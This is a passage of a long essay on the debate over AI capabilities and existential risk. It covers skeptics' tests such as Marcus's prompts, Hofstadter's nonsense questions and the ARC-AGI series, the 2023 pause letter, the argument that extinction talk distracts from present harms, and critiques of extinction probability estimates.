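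An identical answer every time looks like the result of some correction. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to write and rank sample answers for training, but that work was general and is not evidence that anyone corrected the answers to the critics' particular questions.

There are better reasons to think that leakage was a small part of the story:

- Alexander had tried a conceptually similar question alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign of planted answers.
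- A commenter on the GPT-4 post reworded a couple of the questions, and GPT-4 did just as well.
- The copies on the internet mostly came with the wrong answers attached. As another commenter pointed out, a model that merely stitched together text it had seen would have learned to tell the juice drinker that he was dead.

These checks used a handful of questions and no fixed procedure. They make deliberate patching unlikely as a general explanation, but they could not show how well GPT-4 would do on unpublished problems.

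Marcus moved on to new failures, such as GPT-4 getting the third word of a sentence wrong. Its defenders blamed how the software splits text into tokens, which hides individual letters and can make counting awkward. Marcus also complained that, without knowing the training data, nobody could predict which problems GPT-4 would solve. This complaint holds up better than most of the examples. But if language models can never solve some class of everyday problems, as one of the forum's commenters argued, somebody should be able to build a test of those problems that the models fail every year.

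### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 questions that have no sensible answer. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called the replies "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea.

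He was arguing about consciousness, and he limited his claim more carefully than Marcus had. He wrote that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might one day recognize absurd questions, but he thought a system that knew itself as people do was at least decades away. He asked readers not to hold him to that.

GPT-3's mistakes on most of the questions turned out to be easy to fix. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* discusses one remedy, a prompt that supplies a stock reply to absurd questions, such as "Yo be real". GPT-3 could therefore tell some nonsense from sense, but did not do so without such a prompt. A commenter on the piece reported that the models behind ChatGPT apparently handled his examples correctly but still made things up elsewhere.

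### ARC-AGI, a test designed to resist memorization

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data. A test of intelligence should instead measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He built a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule in one puzzle is to fill every area enclosed by green lines with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret, so published solutions were of little use.

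For five years, models' low scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles looked like the lasting failure that skeptics needed. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. The secret test puzzles have the same format but different rules, so the training explains some of the jump but hardly all of it. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%.

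Chollet said at the time that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and might score under 30% on a harder sequel. ARC Prize, the foundation he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had set up to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and the reasoning models of the day scored only a few percent. Less than a year later, in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 77%.

The puzzles in both sets were static, or "passive" in the wording of ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. In one of them, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols and has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. People can solve every game. Solving a level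 is not enough for full marks, because every wasted action also lowers the score.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

The difference came from the harness, the software that controls which tools a model has and what it remembers from one request to the next. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Under the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and the software compressed histories that grew too long. This run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 under the Standard harness. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even when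 its reasoning setting was switched off.

OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and compressing the history had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

Comparisons between models should use the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump in one generation. The 99.9% is more relevant to judging danger, because a company that deploys a model, or a criminal who misuses it, will use the best software available. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary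 and inaccessible to rival developers, but according to TNW it uses documented features that any developer can call. Nvidia also built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level.

ARC Prize had itself predicted that even when models could solve the games, they would need many more actions than people do. At its highest reasoning setting, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize openly reported that its prediction had failed, and it still does not call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

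The table sets each test beside the results and the response of the people who devised it.

| Test | Later results | Skeptics' next step |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (2011) | Above 90% by 2019 | Accepted the pass, denied that it showed common sense |
| Marcus's GPT-2 prompts (January 2020) | GPT-3: 5 to 7 of 9 in 2022; GPT-4: 9 of 9 in 2023 | Said the general problems remained; new prompts |
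| Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 prompts (August 2020) | GPT-3: 4.5 of 6 in 2022; GPT-4: 6 of 6 in 2023 | Offered a bet that GPT-4 would still fail often |
| Hofstadter's nonsense questions (2022) | Models behind ChatGPT reportedly handled them by 2023 | Changed his mind about the technology |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% in 2020; 75.7% and 87.5% in December 2024; 98% in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | A few percent at launch; about 77% in February 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 |
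| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% at launch; 62.7% (Standard) and 99.9% (Provider Adapter) in September 2026 | Considering tests of open-ended innovation |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks (December 2024) | Undecided until the end of 2027 | None yet |

### The tests still open

Marcus has also offered to bet on his view. In June 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk to a bet on the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk did not accept, but on 30 December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a smaller bet on the terms given in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*.

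Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Four are tasks one might expect ordinary adults to manage, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, or picking up almost any new video game within hours. Harder tasks include writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The list also includes Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. A panel of judges decides, and it should not count a system built at great expense for a single task.

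Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. The list of tasks also favors Marcus, because only seven remain without the prize-winning book, screenplay and discovery, and Brundage needs at least one of those three. A bet on whether AI can do most ordinary intellectual work would have been closer. Astra's results on unfamiliar games favor Brundage on one task, but those were small puzzle games with fixed rules, which are much narrower than the "almost any" video game the task requires.

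The complaint about reliability also still holds. TNW reported that in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on knowledge questions, down from 92% for the model it replaced. Marcus has since restated his 2022 claim to be that scaling training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning, and he thinks it still stands. That is hard to test now because developers also added reward training and tools. Even if he was right that more data would not be enough, developers found other ways to pass his tests. The forecast that matters for existential AI risk is about whatever they build, whether or not they use his preferred methods.

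### Who connected the tests to existential risk

Pinker raised existential risk in the dispute in order to dismiss it, and he based his argument mainly on his idea of intelligence. His prediction about blunders could be wrong without weakening that argument, but Alexander still held the prediction against him in their 2026 exchange of letters.

Marcus came to worry about the dangers of AI, which skeptics are often thought to dismiss. In his articles on GPT-2 and GPT-3, he wanted researchers to change their methods and the public to distrust the output. By the time of his bet with Brundage, he worried about rapid progress if work on aligning AI with human values did not keep up. It is consistent to believe that today's models reason poorly and that better ones would be dangerous.

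In 2022, according to Aaronson, Hofstadter was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, yet terrified of how powerful such systems would become. He went further in a 2023 interview about progress and risk, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*.

Levesque and his colleagues proposed the Winograd schemas as a test of thinking and made no argument about catastrophe. ARC Prize likewise describes its series as a measure of the gap between current AI and general intelligence. Chollet did address the danger in a 2017 essay, two years before his first puzzles, where he argued that an "intelligence explosion" is implausible. He wrote that a mind's abilities depend on its body, its environment and the civilization around it, and that bottlenecks outside the mind would slow any machine that tried to improve itself. Scores on grid puzzles are not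 direct evidence for or against that argument.

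## 2023: the pause letter and the argument that extinction talk distracts

Marcus, Alexander and Pinker argued about blunders mostly on blogs, for readers who already followed AI. The audience grew after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Within weeks newspapers and legislators were discussing whether AI could end humanity. Many critics replied that this discussion did harm because it drew attention away from people AI was already hurting.

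### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), products already on the market could stay there and most AI research could continue.

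The letter gives its reasons as four questions. Two concern a flood of machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs, which the models of 2023 could already contribute to. The other two concern nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control of civilization. The Future of Life Institute also wanted watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and new regulators. By early May the letter had about 27,500 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus, and the count on the institute's website later reached 31,810.

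The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and its supporting footnote cites the Stochastic Parrots paper first. This is an odd citation, because that paper argued that people mistake fluent text for intelligence. The same footnote lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report, so it groups together two bodies of work about very different dangers.

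### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

Gebru and her three co-authors answered on 31 March in a statement from DAIR (2023), the institute she had founded. They agreed with the letter's request for watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but objected that it steered the discussion towards "imagined" digital minds and away from present harms. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were reproducing oppression and polluting the information supply, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They blamed the letter's focus on longtermism, an ethical outlook that gives great weight to the far future, and wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

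The ranking in the statement depends on the claim that the danger is imaginary. Without the words "imagined", "hypothetical" and "fantasized", the statement is still a good argument for transparency laws, but it gives little reason to rank the letter's other concerns lower. It contains no argument that very capable systems are impossible or far away. It refers back to the 2021 paper, which dealt with models up to GPT-3.

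They also overstated their complaint when they wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". The letter has nothing on data workers or the taking of data, but it does include a question about propaganda, a call for watermarks, and an objection to "unelected tech leaders" making the decisions. In its FAQ, published the same day, the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power as harms it cared about, said it had supported the EU's AI Act, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio similarly cited discrimination and autonomous weapons as current harms that regulation would reduce.

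Not everyone who signed the pause letter was worried about extinction. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories and heard back from 37. Hardly any of the 37 had expected a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line and signed anyway. The respondents' worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and overlapped heavily with those of the letter's critics. The study was an MIT course project without peer review, and the quarter who replied may have been the ones keenest to explain themselves. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that the signatories did not care about present harms.

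### The extinction statement and the *Nature* editorial

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Goudarzi names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The statement did not include a policy, a probability or an explanation of how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it, and critics had little to dispute except who had signed.

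In her reply, Bender attacked the motives behind the warnings, comparing the "AI bros" to the villains in *Scooby-Doo*, who frighten people with a fake monster so that nobody looks at what they are doing. Goudarzi asked why companies kept releasing a technology that frightened them so much. That is a fair question for Altman and Hassabis, but it does not apply to Hinton, who had left Google weeks earlier. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he left mainly so that he could criticize the company freely.

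Others repeated that the danger was fictional. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had answered Hinton on 15 May by warning against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science", and wrote that the real risks were already here. In The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, a group of European researchers called superhuman AI even more speculative than general AI.

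The journal *Nature* joined the criticism in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, the editors argued that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations, encourages investment in AI firms, weakens the case for regulating them, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The editors also compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Their conclusion therefore rests mostly on the premise that the warnings serve companies, and less on the premise that attention is scarce.

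Advances in AI can disprove the claim that the danger is imaginary, but not the claim that the warnings serve companies. That second claim, like Bender's argument about motive, is not evidence about the size of the danger. The claim about scarce attention is compatible with any view of AI, and testing it requires evidence about what newspapers, legislators and funders do.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) attacked the editorial on other grounds. Price, a philosopher who signed the pause letter, had already published a reply with the historian Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares the editors to the managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 over engineers' objections. NASA's managers put the risk of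 catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman it was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats that as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species.

The obvious objection is that this reasoning would let a sufficiently awful story, however unlikely, justify forbidding anything. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that leading scientists in the field are among those claiming them. He has a good case against dismissing the risk, which *Nature* came close to doing when it wrote of "fearmongering narratives". But a low bar for taking a risk seriously does not determine how much money it should get, which also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

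### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The distraction argument is older than the letter. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the systems already in use, and some of the academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, said much the same about stories of superintelligence. In 2023 it became the standard reply to anyone who mentioned extinction. Few people spelled it out, but it needs at least three premises:

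1. The attention that the public, the press, legislators and funders give to AI's harms is limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of that attention away from present harms.
3. People whom AI harms now are worse off as a result.

The first premise is true of any one institution in any one week, because a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. Over a year it is less clear. Attention to AI grew sharply in 2023, and some people drawn in by warnings of extinction may have gone on to follow present harms such as deepfakes. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders expressed both views in an essay first published in the *New York Times* and republished on Schneier on Security as *AI Risks*. They warned readers not to let the apocalypse "strategically distract" from immediate concerns, and a few paragraphs later wrote that civilization is surely big enough to tackle more than one problem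 at a time.

For the second premise there is an experiment, at least as far as the public is concerned.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. In each experiment, one group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, one saw five about immediate harms such as bias, one saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

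Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If extinction talk distracts, the group that read about existential threats should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
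|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (5-point scale) | – | +0.25 (5-point); +0.31* (10-point) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (5-point) | – | +0.12* (5-point); +0.14* (10-point) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36* (10-point) | +0.07* (10-point) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42* (10-point) | +0.11* (10-point) |

An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of hypotheses. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no estimate for that study.

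Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first study, it made them slightly more worried about those harms. In the third study, participants generally rated existential harm as much less likely than immediate harm and about equal in impact.

One result supports the distraction argument. In the second study, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, a drop that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third study had more participants and found no such drop, so chance is a reasonable explanation, but "no consistent evidence" summarizes the paper better than its title does.

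The study's design may also miss some of the distraction. Participants could rate every risk as serious, but a front page has room for only one lead story. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a biased welfare algorithm, readers lose any concern the second story would have raised. Comparing participants with people who read nothing doesn't measure that loss. Participants also read only a few headlines once, which is much less exposure than months of coverage.

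The experiments provide no direct evidence about legislators or funders. Legislators have limited staff time and room in a bill, and foundations have limited budgets. Either group could shift its attention towards extinction while voters' worries stayed the same. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went further and took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives a better reading. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction occurs in agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention. The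 review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented harms hard to see.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners who want the public to engage with AI policy, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilization, while concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction talk has not captured much of the public's attention.

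### Legislators, funders and companies

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the institutional version of the distraction argument from newspaper and blog sources. In this version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they ask for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. For each of these four effects, they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

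They found the case weak nearly everywhere. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives dominate policy in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy did so by playing down risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

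The veto is less reassuring than they suggest, because a legislature spends months on a bill before it reaches a governor, and the distraction argument is about that time. They also grant that Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasized existential risk, which they consider natural for an international meeting. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. His affiliation is no reason to reject the analysis, but it is relevant because the analysis usually gives the same side the benefit of the doubt.

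Joy Buolamwini, who runs the Algorithmic Justice League, was among those who warned in 2023 that talk of extinction would draw money away from work on AI's present harms. That claim is the easiest part of the argument to check. In August of that year the Ford Foundation gave her organization $1.33 million over three years and Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two. Both grants were larger per year than the foundation's earlier grants to the same groups. In November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Grants take months to arrange, so these figures rule out only a quick collapse in funding, and nobody can know what the foundations would have given without the letter.

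A UK House of Lords committee also made the distraction argument, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee said catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, but it put present harms first because it thought catastrophe less likely than the warnings suggested.

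The critics' best evidence is how the companies behaved. Altman asked the US Senate for regulation on 16 May 2023, and Schneier and Sanders point out that rules that are expensive to follow would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Meanwhile, large American companies were lobbying to keep their general-purpose models out of the strictest part of the EU's AI Act. Companies using extinction talk as a diversion would welcome rules on future systems and resist rules on the products they already sell, but so would companies that believe the danger is real and want to make money in the meantime.

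Even if all three premises were true, the distraction argument would also have to show that moving attention from present harms to extinction does more harm than good. Any topic that draws attention takes it from others, so people who call extinction talk a distraction have already judged that the risk is small or that attention would do nothing to reduce it. In 2023 that judgment usually came from the capability premise, so the argument depended more on claims that AI was weak than it appeared to. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) avoided the comparison by arguing that people should discuss both, but that doesn't settle which to prioritize when two proposals compete for the same clause in a bill.

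### Marcus, Hinton and Hofstadter

Marcus and Bender had similar opinions of language models in March 2023 but took opposite sides on the letter. Marcus gave his reasons a few days after it appeared, in a newsletter essay called *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He still thought large language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence, and he did not see rapidly self-improving machines as an immediate possibility. His near-term fear was what he called mediocre AI, meaning unreliable software with a vast number of users and access to the outside world.

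Marcus then described how mediocre AI could lead to catastrophe. Criminals and terrorists could use language models for fraud and propaganda, and an attack combined with mass disinformation might escalate to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen. He thought this might not literally wipe out humanity and said nobody knew how likely it was, except that the probability was not zero. On this view, a skeptic about AI's abilities can rank catastrophe high, because the danger comes from what people do with bad software. But that skepticism also weakens his argument, since bad software should be a poor assistant to terrorists too.

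Hinton moved for the opposite reason. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, he told the *New York Times* when he left Google, and he no longer did. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review* the same week he said he had "suddenly switched" his views, and gave several reasons:

- The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suspected that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's.
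- Critics used to say that people learn from a few examples and neural networks need enormous numbers. Large language models, once trained, pick up new tasks very quickly.
- Ten thousand copies of a network can each learn something different and share it at once, which people can't do.

The first reason is the weakest, since a connection in a brain and a weight in a network may not be comparable, and knowing many facts is different from being able to plan. The third applies to any digital system, even one that understands nothing, and was just as true in 2013. It mattered to Hinton in 2023 because the copies had become capable enough to worry about.

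Douglas Hofstadter described a slower collapse of his earlier beliefs in an interview released that summer. He had always thought that computers could match human intelligence in principle, but the goal had seemed too distant to worry him. Then computers mastered chess, then Go, then translation, and later began to give intelligible answers to hard questions and write poetry. The design of these newer systems unsettled him most, because information passes through their networks in only one direction as they choose each word. His own theory of mind rests on loops, in which a system represents itself, and he had not believed that a one-way network could produce anything like deep thinking. He found it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, and thought that it might otherwise leave people as far behind as cockroaches are behind people now.

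Neither man ran an experiment, and Hofstadter had called GPT-3 clueless only a year before. But both said which belief they had given up and what they had seen that changed their minds. Yann LeCun looked at the same models and told the BBC in June that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

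## 2023–2025: reasons to put present harms first that do not assume weak AI

A dismissal like LeCun's gets harder to defend each time a model improves. Other critics gave reasons to put present harms first that a better model would not obviously weaken. Some disputed the figures that go into the priority rule. Others rejected the rule itself, or thought the real danger was the people who own the AI systems. The dates matter because an argument published before the models became impressive can't be an excuse invented afterwards.

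### Unreliable probabilities

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor challenged estimates of the probability of AI extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil). They had no objection to forecasting as an academic exercise, but they were concerned about governments relying on it. They argued that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a probability is not such a reason unless the forecaster explains where it came from. Their example was a restriction on releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download. It would burden companies and users because of a risk they may have good grounds to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to such people, and think all three fail for extinction by AI.

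Estimating a risk by induction requires similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of comparable drivers. The estimate may vary by 20% depending on which drivers are chosen, but that is accurate enough for insurance. Forecasters of AI extinction have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

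Estimating a risk by deduction requires a theory. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to end agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and regulation. Some forecasters estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but that has no bearing on whether people would lose control of it.

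That leaves judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, tried to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
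| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers offered money for persuading others.

A good track record doesn't settle whom to believe either. Suppose one forecaster always knows and reports the true probability of an event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart by the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. They assume the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on rare events, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. But roughly 1,000 of those would have to be about rare events, and nobody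 has 1,000 questions with known outcomes that resemble human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score also has no upper limit on the penalty for giving a tiny probability to an event that then happens, so a cautious forecaster rounds up. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

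Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied a month later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She pointed to the site's question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The crowd's estimate was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The forecast was a success, but invasions are much more common than extinctions, so it does little to show that anyone can forecast extinction. Her better point is that people who refuse to give a number still have a view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and nobody can hold that without some idea of how large the risk is with and without the restriction.

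Aryeh Englander, a reader, raised the same objection in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil. He wrote that anyone who recommends policies that still help if the risk is negligible should check that they also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government must justify restricting people but not leaving them alone. But that treats inaction as the safe default, which it is not if the danger is real. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under uncertainty, makes this point about delay, which it says "carries its own risks". The Institute for Law & AI argues for keeping governments' options open, on the assumption that AI could plausibly bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. Both camps want measures that work across a wide range of futures, and they disagree mainly about whether to include restrictions on developers.

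In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, emphasizing the powers a government would need more than the numbers. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes them as objecting that extraordinary interventions restrict activity "based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones", limit the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal processes of governance. This objection doesn't depend on any forecast. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

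Better models do not supply a reference class for extinction, so they leave most of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument intact. But their ranking rested partly on a judgment about capability, and a model that clearly matched people at real work would count against it. Over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if they agreed, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. They withheld that support because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought were weak evidence of what AI could do in the world.

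### What known victims are owed

Some critics object to weighing present harms and existential risk on one scale. People AI has already harmed can often name the injury and the company or official responsible. On this view, they have a claim to redress, and the wrongdoer may not refuse it on the grounds that the money would do more expected good elsewhere. A driver who crashes into a neighbor's car owes the neighbor a repair even if a malaria charity could put the money to better use. The victims of a future catastrophe have not yet been wronged, and many of them may never be born.

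Philosophers developed both halves of this argument before the debate about language models. David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) cites Chiara Cordelli's 2016 work on duties of repair and the view, found in a 1973 article by Jan Narveson, that creating additional happy people has no value in itself.

In AI, Gebru has done the most to advocate for known victims. According to TIME, her institute studies the industry's dependence on workers in poorly paid, insecure jobs, many of them in the Global South, and traces the ideas of people who want to build AGI. With the philosopher Émile P. Torres, she coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them expect technology to transform the human condition.

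In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that the moral outlook behind the pursuit of AGI comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the 20th century. They also argue that eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread among the people pursuing AGI. They say this leads to systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. One historical link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

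But the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, which is still used. Gebru and Torres can reply that they are also describing what AGI's builders believe and do now. That empirical claim matters for whether to trust those builders, but it matters less for whether AI could kill everyone, and a person can fear that outcome without accepting any of the seven movements. In the hospital software example, extinction could still take priority even though only people alive today were counted.

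The contrast between known victims and speculative future people is also weaker if a catastrophe could come within a few decades, because most of the people it would kill are already alive. They have a claim not to have a company impose a lethal risk on them without asking. Defenders of the argument can reply that a claim to compensation for an actual injury is stronger than a claim against a mere risk, which is plausible for what a company owes the people it has hurt. But a government also has to consider people nobody can name in advance when it divides its regulators' time, as it does with building codes and aviation rules.

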